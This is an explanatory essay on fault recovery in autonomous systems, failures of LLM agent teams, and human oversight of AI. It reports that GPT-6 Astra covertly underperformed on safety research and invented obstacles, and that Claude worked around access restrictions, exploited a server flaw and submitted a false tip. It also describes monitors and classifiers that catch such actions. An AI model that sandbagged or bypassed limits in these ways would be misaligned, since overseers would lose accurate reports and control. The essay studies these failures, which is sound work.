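OpenAI found a different hidden failure in GPT-6 Astra after staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes the company's test with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol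 showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and the company says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. If the model had refused, the researchers would at least have known to find someone else for the job. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

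An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed it as well. Suppose an older model completes 12% of items on every kind of work, while a newer one completes 16% on most work and 10% on safety research. If safety research makes up 5% of the benchmark, the newer model's average is

0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 10% = 15.7%

The overall score rises from 12% to 15.7% even though the newer model is worse at safety research. Reporting the safety research score separately would reveal the drop, but a low score could just mean that the safety tasks were harder. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations because it kept the tasks matched and changed how it presented them.

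Most of Rabanser and colleagues' metrics would not catch this failure either. A model that did poor work on the same safety tasks every time would score well on consistency. Tests that reword the instructions would also miss the failure if every version still described the work as safety research. The confidence scores come from the agent's own assessment of its work, which is weak evidence when the agent is concealing poor work. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such problems from their study and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

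The two OpenAI models also show why a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate but treated safety research like any other work. A laboratory that had checked Sol for covert underperformance, found none and then switched to GPT-6 Astra would have had that problem despite its earlier check. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change of model could affect, since evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply. The airline would have to do the same with each new agent, including the one it had waited a year to buy.

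## How autonomous systems recover from faults, and what recovery costs

Testing cannot cover every situation, so even a carefully tested system will have some faults in use. The damage they cause depends on how well the system recovers.

Weyns and Georgeff (2010) describe a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry loads around an industrial site while obstacles block paths, staff close off areas and vehicles leave for maintenance. Suppose a warehouse has 50 such vehicles, and vehicle 7 stops halfway down an aisle, with a pallet on board, because its laser scanner has failed. Recovery has five stages:

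1. Detection: the fleet's software notices that vehicle 7 has gone silent.
2. Diagnosis: the software or a technician works out whether the scanner, the whole vehicle or only the radio link has failed.
3. Containment: the software closes the aisle so that no other vehicle gets stuck behind vehicle 7.
4. Repair: the vehicle restarts its scanner, and if that doesn't work, a technician replaces it.
5. Return to service: vehicle 7 drives a short test route before it gets another job.

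The order of the recovery steps can vary. The software can, and usually should, close the aisle before anyone knows what went wrong. Skipping diagnosis is riskier because the system may try a fix that doesn't address the fault, such as restarting a scanner that has a cracked lens.

### Fast repair and rare failure

If vehicle 7 runs for 100 hours between failures and each repair takes 10 hours, its availability (the fraction of time it is in working order) is

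100 / (100 + 10) = 90.9%

Halving the repair time has exactly the same effect as doubling the time between failures:

100 / (100 + 5) = 200 / (200 + 10) = 95.2%

Faster repair and rarer failure can give the same availability, because availability depends only on the ratio of the time between failures to the repair time. But a warehouse operator may still prefer one improvement to the other. Over 2,100 hours, faster repair means 20 breakdowns of five hours each, while rarer failure means 10 breakdowns of ten hours each. If every breakdown damages a pallet, rarer failure is better. If instead every breakdown delays a pallet of frozen food that keeps for six hours, faster repair is better, because the ten-hour breakdowns would spoil all ten loads and the five-hour breakdowns would spoil none.

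Repair time here starts at the moment of failure, so it includes the time before anybody notices. If vehicle 7 usually sits in its aisle for five hours before a worker finds it, an automatic alarm would halve the downtime. Adding the alarm is probably much cheaper than building a vehicle that fails half as often.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The simplest alarm uses a heartbeat, a short signal a component sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Scheutz and Kramer, in *Reflection and Reasoning Mechanisms for Failure Detection and Recovery*, describe a robot whose software components all send heartbeats, so a missing heartbeat indicates a failure.

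The designer has to decide how long to wait before raising the alarm. Suppose each of the 50 vehicles sends one heartbeat a second, and the radio loses 1% of them at random. Raising the alarm after a single missed heartbeat would cause about 43,000 false alarms a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut this to about four, but a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second covers six metres in those three seconds. Real losses also come in bursts, for example when a steel rack blocks the signal, so false alarms would be more common than four a day.

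A heartbeat signal shows only that a component is running. A broken scanner that reports an empty aisle every second, whatever is in front of it, still sends a normal heartbeat. A runtime monitor can catch some of these failures because it checks a running system's behavior against written requirements.

Farrell and colleagues describe a case study on grabbing space debris with a robotic arm. Its 20 requirements include avoiding collisions, touching the object in the right place and applying the right force. Runtime monitors could detect faults that engineers deliberately introduced. The tests also revealed gaps between requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do. A monitor checks only written requirements, so it would miss a hazard that nobody had foreseen.

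Kumar and Cohen, in *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, discuss a design by Hägg that is meant to catch a wider range of problems. Separate "sentinel" agents listen to the other agents' messages, build models of those agents and look for inconsistencies. Kumar and Cohen considered this unrealistic for systems like their own, whose agents exchanged too many messages for sentinels to analyse them all.

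### Choosing what to do next

Engineers often organise recovery as a loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. In the warehouse, it could work like this:

- **Monitor:** the software collects every vehicle's position, battery level and heartbeat.
- **Analyse:** it finds that vehicle 7 has been silent for three seconds in the middle of a job.
- **Plan:** it works out routes that avoid the aisle.
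- **Execute:** it sends those routes to the other vehicles.
- **Knowledge:** all four steps use the same map, job list and record of each vehicle's state.

The loop depends on accurate information. If vehicle 7's last reported position is out of date, the software may close the wrong aisle.

When a plan fails, a belief-desire-intention agent, which stores beliefs, goals and commitments, keeps its goal and looks for another plan that suits the current situation. Weyns and Georgeff compare this to a person at a door that won't open, who tries a key and then rings the buzzer. Programmers don't have to specify a response to every possible failure, but they do have to supply enough alternative plans. Farrell and colleagues see this approach as complementary to MAPE-K, because MAPE-K makes the structure of adaptation explicit, while the belief-desire-intention model makes the reasons for each choice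 explicit.

The vehicles that Weyns and Georgeff describe can also switch jobs after accepting one. An agent representing each load requests offers from nearby vehicles and provisionally accepts one. Until the vehicle picks up the load, either side can cancel if a better match appears. If vehicle 7 broke down on its way to a pallet, another vehicle could take the job, but if it broke down with the pallet on board, somebody would have to unload it first. In tests at industrial sites, this method raised throughput by up to 50% compared with fixed assignments, though it doubled the communication bandwidth the fleet needed. Flexibility that helps with breakdowns can therefore also make a fleet more efficient.

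Scheutz and Kramer tested automatic repair on a real robot. A person gave it spoken commands to guide it past obstacles to a place from which it could transmit data. The researchers ran the task 15 times in each of four conditions:

- Nothing failed.
- They shut down the speech production software, and the robot restarted it.
- They shut down one of two registries, the programs that keep track of all the other components, and the second registry restarted it.
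- They disabled speech recognition for good, and the robot switched to typed commands.

Scheutz and Kramer found no significant difference in how long the task took (p = 0.91). Fifteen runs per condition are too few to rule out a small delay, and the robot may not have needed to speak when it lost its speech software. They acknowledge that losing the motors while driving would be different. The second registry fixed a serious weakness in their earlier design, in which the robot couldn't recover if the computer running its only registry failed.

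### Going back and making up for mistakes

Software can often recover by returning to an earlier state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state, and a rollback restores that copy so the program can redo the work since then. Frequent checkpoints mean less work to redo, but saving them takes time. The share of time lost is roughly

c / T + T / (2M)

where c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T is the interval between checkpoints and M is the mean time between failures. The second term is there because a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when T = √(2cM). If the warehouse's planning computer crashes once every 100 hours and needs 0.02 hours (72 seconds) to save a checkpoint, the best interval is √(2 × 0.02 × 100) = 2 hours. Checkpoints and lost work then take up 2% of its time.

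Nobody can roll back a physical action, but a compensating action can offset some of its effects. Suppose the software has reserved a loading dock, sent a truck there and loaded half an order before finding the other half missing. It can have the pallets unloaded, redirect the driver and release the dock, but the driver has still lost half an hour, and any pallet crushed along the way is still damaged. Compensation can also fail partway through, so it makes sense to leave any irreversible step until everything else has succeeded.

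### Backups and votes

A backup takes over when a component stops. Kumar and Cohen distinguish warm backups, which first have to catch up with the failed process, from hot backups, which receive the same input all along and can take over immediately. They object that these copies do no useful work until something fails.

Kumar and Cohen's own system relies on brokers, agents that pass each request to another agent that can handle it. Brokers back one another up while doing their normal work. Each broker sends its neighbours a list of the agents registered with it, and if that broker disappears, the neighbours try to contact those agents directly. The system keeps working as long as one broker is still running, although agents may have to resend requests that were in progress. Brokers can also refuse requests, so that one faulty agent can't bring down the system by sending too many.

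Backups of this kind don't help when a component keeps running but gives wrong answers. To handle that kind of fault, designers can run several copies of the component and take a vote. If a trusted device counts the votes, a group of 2f + 1 copies can outvote f faulty ones, so three copies are enough when one of them is faulty.

Vehicles that have no trusted device must reach agreement by sending one another messages. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that this requires

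n ≥ 3f + 1

where n is the number of members and f is the number that may be faulty in any way at all, including by telling different members different things.

Three vehicles can't tolerate even one such fault. Suppose vehicle C tells A that an aisle is open but tells B that it is closed. When A and B compare messages, A can't tell whether C sent B something different or B is misreporting what C sent. If there is a fourth vehicle, D, and C tells it that the aisle is open, the three working vehicles can compare what they received. Each ends up with two reports of "open" and one of "closed", so they all make the same decision.

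The proof assumes that every message arrives intact, that receivers know who sent it and that they can detect a missing message. Tolerating one faulty vehicle takes a group of four and tolerating two takes seven, though smaller groups are enough if vehicles can also sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge. In a group of n vehicles, one round in which every vehicle sends a message to every other takes n × (n − 1) messages, which is 12 for four vehicles and 42 for seven.

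The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that no more than f members are faulty. If each of four vehicles is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are faulty at once only about 0.06% of the time. But if they all run the same software, and a bug in the map leads all four to agree on a wrong answer another 0.5% of the time, the group fails about nine times as often.

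One remedy is N-version voting, in which the copies are programs written from the same specification by different teams working independently. This guards against one team's mistakes but not against a mistake in the specification. Voting also fails when most members are badly placed to judge. If a pillar blocks the view so that each of three vehicles is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time. Saidi and colleagues find that majority voting doesn't necessarily make a group more reliable and requires a lot of communication, so their rule relies on better-placed vehicles instead.

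### Trying again

A delivery might take twenty steps, such as reading a pallet's label, lifting the pallet and crossing a junction. As with the twenty-step invoices, a 95% success rate per step means that only 36% of deliveries succeed if the vehicle can't recover from mistakes. Now suppose the vehicle detects 80% of its failures and tries each failed step once more. The success rate for each step becomes

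q + (1 − q) × d × r = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

where q is the success rate of the first attempt, d is the share of failures that the vehicle detects and r is the success rate of the second attempt. All twenty steps then succeed 0.988²⁰, or about 79%, of the time.

Additional retries add little because one step in a hundred fails without the vehicle detecting it. Even with unlimited retries, only 81% of deliveries would succeed. Raising the fault detection rate from 80% to 95%, with a single retry, would increase successful deliveries to 91%. A designer who has to choose between more retries and better detection should usually improve detection first.

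The 79% figure depends on a second attempt being as likely to succeed as the first. That is a reasonable assumption if a passing forklift briefly blocked the camera, but not if the label has faded, because the camera will probably misread it again. If only half of retries succeed, the success rate per step is 97%, and 54% of deliveries succeed. If retries never succeed, the delivery success rate falls back to 36%.

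A shared cause can also hide the failure. A vehicle that rechecks a faded label with the camera that misread it may confirm its mistake, so both d and r are low for this kind of fault. A check that works differently, such as weighing the pallet or reading a radio tag, is more likely to catch the mistake.

False alarms make things worse too. If the vehicle also wrongly rejects 5% of its successful steps and repeats them, more than half of its retries are unnecessary. Some of these retries spoil work that was fine, so the share of successful deliveries falls from 79% to 75%.

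### How groups of language-model agents fail

Failures are often harder to detect when agents are language models that pass text to one another. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how such groups fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Experts read 150 records of agents at work and developed categories of failure from what they saw. Different experts then applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full dataset has 1,642 records from seven frameworks (software for building groups of agents), and a language model labelled most of the records.

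The resulting taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

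The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They were not all tested on the same tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which framework is best.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of the study, which reported shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from just over 200 records. The categories stayed in the same order when the dataset grew about eightfold.

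Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't prevent these failures, because even capable agents can fail in a badly organised group. Two changes to one framework's design raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. These gains support the argument, but neither change came close to eliminating failures. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents may fail less often or have a different mix of failures.

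*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal, so a system that retries only after an error message would miss these failures. When several language models judged the same runs afterwards, they sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. *LumiMAS* (2025) presents a way to monitor groups of agents in real time, but it mostly covers the first two of Cemri and colleagues' categories and leaves explicit checking of results to future work.

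*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus as a remedy, but consensus can also cause failures. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's forecasts, and in one case the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

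The taxonomy also needs changes when agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that when each agent keeps its own records, losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps don't arise in the same form. Other failures become more severe or change their meaning. For example, hiding a delivery time from a teammate would be a failure, but a haulage company's agent that hides its lowest acceptable price from the warehouse's agent is serving its owner.

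Recovery can also go wrong. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with deployed agents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries. An agent that costs 10 cents per attempt and retries every second would spend $360 an hour on a task that may be impossible. Retries therefore need a limit and a plan for what happens when the agent reaches it.

### When to stop

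Stopping is often the safest plan for a vehicle on a warehouse floor, but a drone can't simply stop in mid-air. In ASUMI, one of Farrell and colleagues' case studies, drones inspect underground mines so that people don't have to enter dangerous areas. GPS doesn't work underground, and a drone may lose its signal, so the project uses a return-to-home function that makes the drone retrace its path and land safely by itself.

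While returning, the drone could fly too close to a wall, hit equipment or, at worst, cause a fire or explosion. The return function also limits the routes a drone can fly. A battery that lasts 20 minutes would allow an 18-minute loop through the mine, but after ten minutes the drone would no longer have enough power to go back the way it came.

Engineers on the project also did a dependent failure analysis, which looks for causes that could disable several parts at once. For example, dust on the cameras might both trigger the drone's return and stop it from finding its way. The team used laboratory experiments and a simulated mine with obstacles such as people, but Farrell and colleagues list getting stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions as an open problem.

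In a case study on robots that inspect nuclear facilities, the safety system is physically separate from the control system and independent of it, so a single cause is less likely to disable both. This protects against more faults than a second copy of the same software would, but the operator has to build and maintain another system.

Most recovery mechanisms look for another way to reach the goal, which is dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. The person at the door in Weyns and Georgeff's example may reasonably try a key and the buzzer, but he shouldn't climb through a window if nobody lets him in.

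AI agents have made this mistake on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic groups the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
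- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages

The last of these looks much like ordinary fault recovery, since one route failed and Claude found another. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. These cases are only examples, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it should.

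Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it had no obstacle to work around. A monitor that looked only for errors would have recorded a successful form submission.

A safer agent would distinguish between something that doesn't work and something it isn't allowed to do. It could retry after a timeout, but it should stop and ask if it meets a demand for payment or a page that requires a login it doesn't have. Similarly, vehicle 7 may drive around an aisle that staff have closed but never through it. Some cases are ambiguous, because a website may return the same error message whether it is overloaded or has blocked the agent. Asking a person in every such case can create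 a backlog like the one that stranded taxis in San Francisco, and asking works only if that person is available and knows enough to take over.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This contains the problem, but Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to see how Claude behaves on the live web.

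Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective safeguard. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not catch a false tip on a website the model was allowed to visit.

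### The price of finding rare failures

Searching for rare failures takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

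Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, found three of the incidents but missed some of the relevant records. The fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only after Anthropic found those records in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one cent per record, the review would have cost $92,000.

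A monitor that stops tasks as they run has to be much more selective than a review of records afterwards, because its false alarms interrupt work. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves a real escape attempt, and a monitor catches nearly all of these but also stops one harmless task in 1,000. It would stop about 100 harmless tasks for every real attempt. A company might accept that in software tests that cost a few cents to run again. In the warehouse, each false alarm could leave a loaded vehicle blocking an aisle until somebody came to check it.

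## Whether the link between people and machines should be seamless

Designers often promise that a system will work seamlessly with its users. This can mean that the system causes little disruption to their work, or that users stop noticing where their own part ends and the machine's begins.

Suppose a hospital installs a program that suggests a dose whenever a doctor prescribes a drug. The suggestion appears on the screen the doctor already uses, so it barely interrupts her. In one version, the suggested dose stays in a shaded box until she accepts it. In another, the program enters the dose directly, which saves a click but makes the dose look exactly like one that she or a colleague typed. If that dose doesn't account for a patient's failing kidneys, she may mistake it for a colleague's decision and leave it unchanged.

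Introducing a machine with little disruption is usually good, since a ward that has to reorganise itself around the machine may work worse than before. It is riskier to hide where the machine's work ends and the doctor's begins, because she can't correct the machine's part unless she knows which part that is.

### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation* how automating a process can make its human operators more important and less able to do their job. She focuses mainly on industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to an operator.

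Automation leaves the operator to handle the cases that were too hard to automate, with less practice than before. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to keep correcting. A former expert who has spent a year watching the controls may be little better than a beginner. People usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

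Automation can still reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose an operator makes 200 decisions a week and gets 1% of the 196 easy ones and 20% of the four hard ones wrong, for a total of about 2.8 mistakes. If a computer takes over the easy decisions and makes no mistakes, while lack of practice doubles the operator's error rate on the hard ones, the total falls to 1.6. But the operator now makes 1.6 mistakes a week on hard decisions instead of 0.8, and those may be the mistakes that cause explosions.

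The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

The remedies add expense or slow the system down. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a rate that people can follow, even when another method would be more efficient. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", unlike the aircraft automation that compensated for ice on the wings without alerting the pilots.

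Not every system needs a person ready to take over. If stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the machine stop itself, and if a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. The ironies matter most for systems like aircraft, which can't just stop but whose crews may have a few minutes to act. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, describes a good division of work on the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The captain decided to ditch, while the flight-control system trimmed the plane and computed the best gliding speed.

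### Complacency and taking back control

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well operators detect automation failures. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some operators and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting failures. But when monitoring was their only task, operators detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

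Boredom alone therefore doesn't explain complacency. People with other work seem to shift their attention away from whatever has been working well, which is often sensible. A doctor with a full waiting room may do the same after a program has suggested a few hundred good doses. Rabanser and colleagues count consistency as part of reliability, but people may also stop checking a system because it is consistent. To keep the doctor alert without becoming less consistent, the program could flag the cases, such as kidney disease, in which its suggestions are less dependable.

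The National Academies cite studies in which people's trust in highly reliable automation split into two clusters after it failed, instead of spreading around an average. A hospital that surveyed its doctors after an automated dosing error might find moderate trust on average, even though hardly any individual doctor reported it.

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem as the operator, but with less time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. Times were longer when drivers were using a handheld device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

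Average takeover times can hide the dangerous cases because, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and collisions are outliers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the spread of takeover times rise and fall together, so a better alert may help the slowest drivers most. Suppose a car gives eight seconds' warning, and takeover times follow a lognormal curve (one with a long tail of slow responses) whose standard deviation stays half the mean. Reducing the mean from four seconds to three would then cut the share of drivers who take over too late from 4.4% to 1.0%.

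*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites evidence that drivers given more time generally take longer to resume control and then perform better. A faster takeover is therefore not necessarily a better one, and a carmaker that tried only to minimise takeover time might end up rushing its drivers.

### When people and AI do better together

Most people who work with AI aren't waiting to take over from it. They receive its advice and make the decision themselves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as

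g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in two conditions and SD is the standard deviation of the scores (they also applied a correction for small samples). People with AI did better than people alone, with g = 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with g = −0.23.

Two of the tasks show how this can happen. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone got 73%. They could have scored the same 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of reviews and their own judgement on the rest. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is higher than any random mixture of their answers could be expected to score. If the people's and the AI's mistakes were independent, someone who always knew which of them to believe would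 have scored about 95%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

The wider results fit this explanation. Combining people with AI brought gains when people were better alone (g = 0.46) and losses when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). As AI improves, it will be better alone on more tasks, and giving a person the final decision on those tasks will make the results worse. That is a serious objection to keeping people involved for the sake of accuracy. A hospital may still have to keep them involved for legal or ethical reasons, and in that case the useful comparison is with doctors working alone.

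Newer systems haven't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

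The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Most of the studies neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence that joint results were better in studies with that feedback.

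Conversation may help as well. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, they got 55.5% right. Talking with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their success rate by an estimated 24 percentage points. Talking with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% by itself, still raised it by 16 points. Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to experiments in which people received an AI's advice but couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the lack of conversation may not be the only reason.

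People who were better at inferring what information the AI had gained more from working with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. This is indirect evidence that the boundary between person and machine should be visible, since a doctor can hardly learn what information a dosing program has if she can't tell which doses came from it.

### What the mammography trial did differently

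In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the images before turning the marks on.

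The table combines the full results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the counts of cancers and readings from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
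| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group had 29% more cancers found at screening, with 44% fewer readings. An interim analysis had already found the same reduction in reading. The share of cancers found at screening is

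found at screening / (found at screening + found between screenings)

which is about 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers might have waited safely until the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes needless treatment less of a worry.

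The trial shows that AI can help radiologists, as it helps people in most experiments. It doesn't contradict the meta-analyses, because it had no group screened by AI alone. Even so, detection improved with much less work, and several features of the workflow may have contributed.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI directed radiologists' attention with a risk score. The 7% of examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found (85%), so the second readings went where they were most useful. Radiologists also knew the score, which the researchers hoped would make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms over the rest.

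The radiologists also remained independent of the AI. They looked at each image before seeing the marks, and they made the final decision. They were instructed to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they could learn from the follow-up of women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues suggest that such learning may be why the gain in detection rose from 20% in the interim analysis to 29%.

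The trial tested all these features together, with one AI program, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues think the larger gain in MASAI could come from the different software or from the workflow. In MASAI, the scores appeared in the radiologists' usual worklists, which limited disruption, and nobody could mistake the AI's marks for a colleague's, which kept the boundary between person and machine clear.

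The interim figures also suggest that radiologists could be spared much more work. Of the examinations, 30,464 scored 7 or below, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Leaving those examinations to the AI would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed the six cancers. Reading some 5,000 examinations to find one cancer is also the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people do badly. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI, and if radiologists had stopped reading most examinations, a trial couldn't show whether the AI had begun to miss more cancers.

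### Adding friction where it helps

Hiding the marks until a radiologist has read the image deliberately adds a little friction. The dosing program could similarly require the doctor to enter her own dose for a dangerous drug before it displays a suggestion, so that she can compare the two. A confirmation step is simpler, since she only has to approve the dose before the order goes through.

However, frequent approvals can become automatic. Bainbridge notes that operators used to be made to keep a log so that they would pay attention, but that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". She also cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Another objection, from *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that people's ability to vary how they work is an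 asset that designers too often try to remove. A mandatory pause could delay an experienced doctor in an emergency.

Both sides can be right if attention is limited. Suppose the doctor has 20 minutes a day to check 200 suggested doses. At six seconds each, she might catch 30% of the dangerous ones. If the program instead asks her about only the riskiest 20, she has a minute for each and might catch 90% of the dangerous doses among them. The share of all dangerous doses she catches is then

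s × c = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

where s is the share of dangerous doses that fall among those 20 and c is the share of these that she catches. Selective checking is better as long as s is above one-third. A fixed limit on the steps an AI agent may take before a person intervenes is less selective, because it calls for attention after a certain amount of work, whether or not that work is risky.

The weakness of this approach is that the program determines when to request human review. If its data omit the failing kidneys, it will both suggest the wrong dose and rank it as safe. The hospital could set some triggers for review itself, such as a list of dangerous drugs, and have a pharmacist check a random sample of the rest.

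### Loosening oversight in stages

The friction of human review can also be temporary. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

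Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription before the patient starts using the cream, while a later review may come too late for that. The schedule therefore protects patients most when the least is known about the system. A hundred approvals are also few enough that a physician might read them all properly.

The reviewers are less likely to see a problem the rarer it is. A problem that affects one patient in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance among the first 500. A problem that affects one in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 500. This review schedule may be acceptable for acne creams but would be reckless for chemotherapy. If Nolla replaced the underlying model, the safest course would be to restart the count.

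### Remote helpers as a cost of autonomy

Some human help is invisible to customers because it comes from a control room. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, a Communications of the ACM article from the early days of driverless taxis, describes Cognicept, a Singapore company with 14 remote operators. When another firm's robot got stuck or lost, an operator looked through its cameras and steered it out of trouble. Cognicept hoped to reduce failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%.

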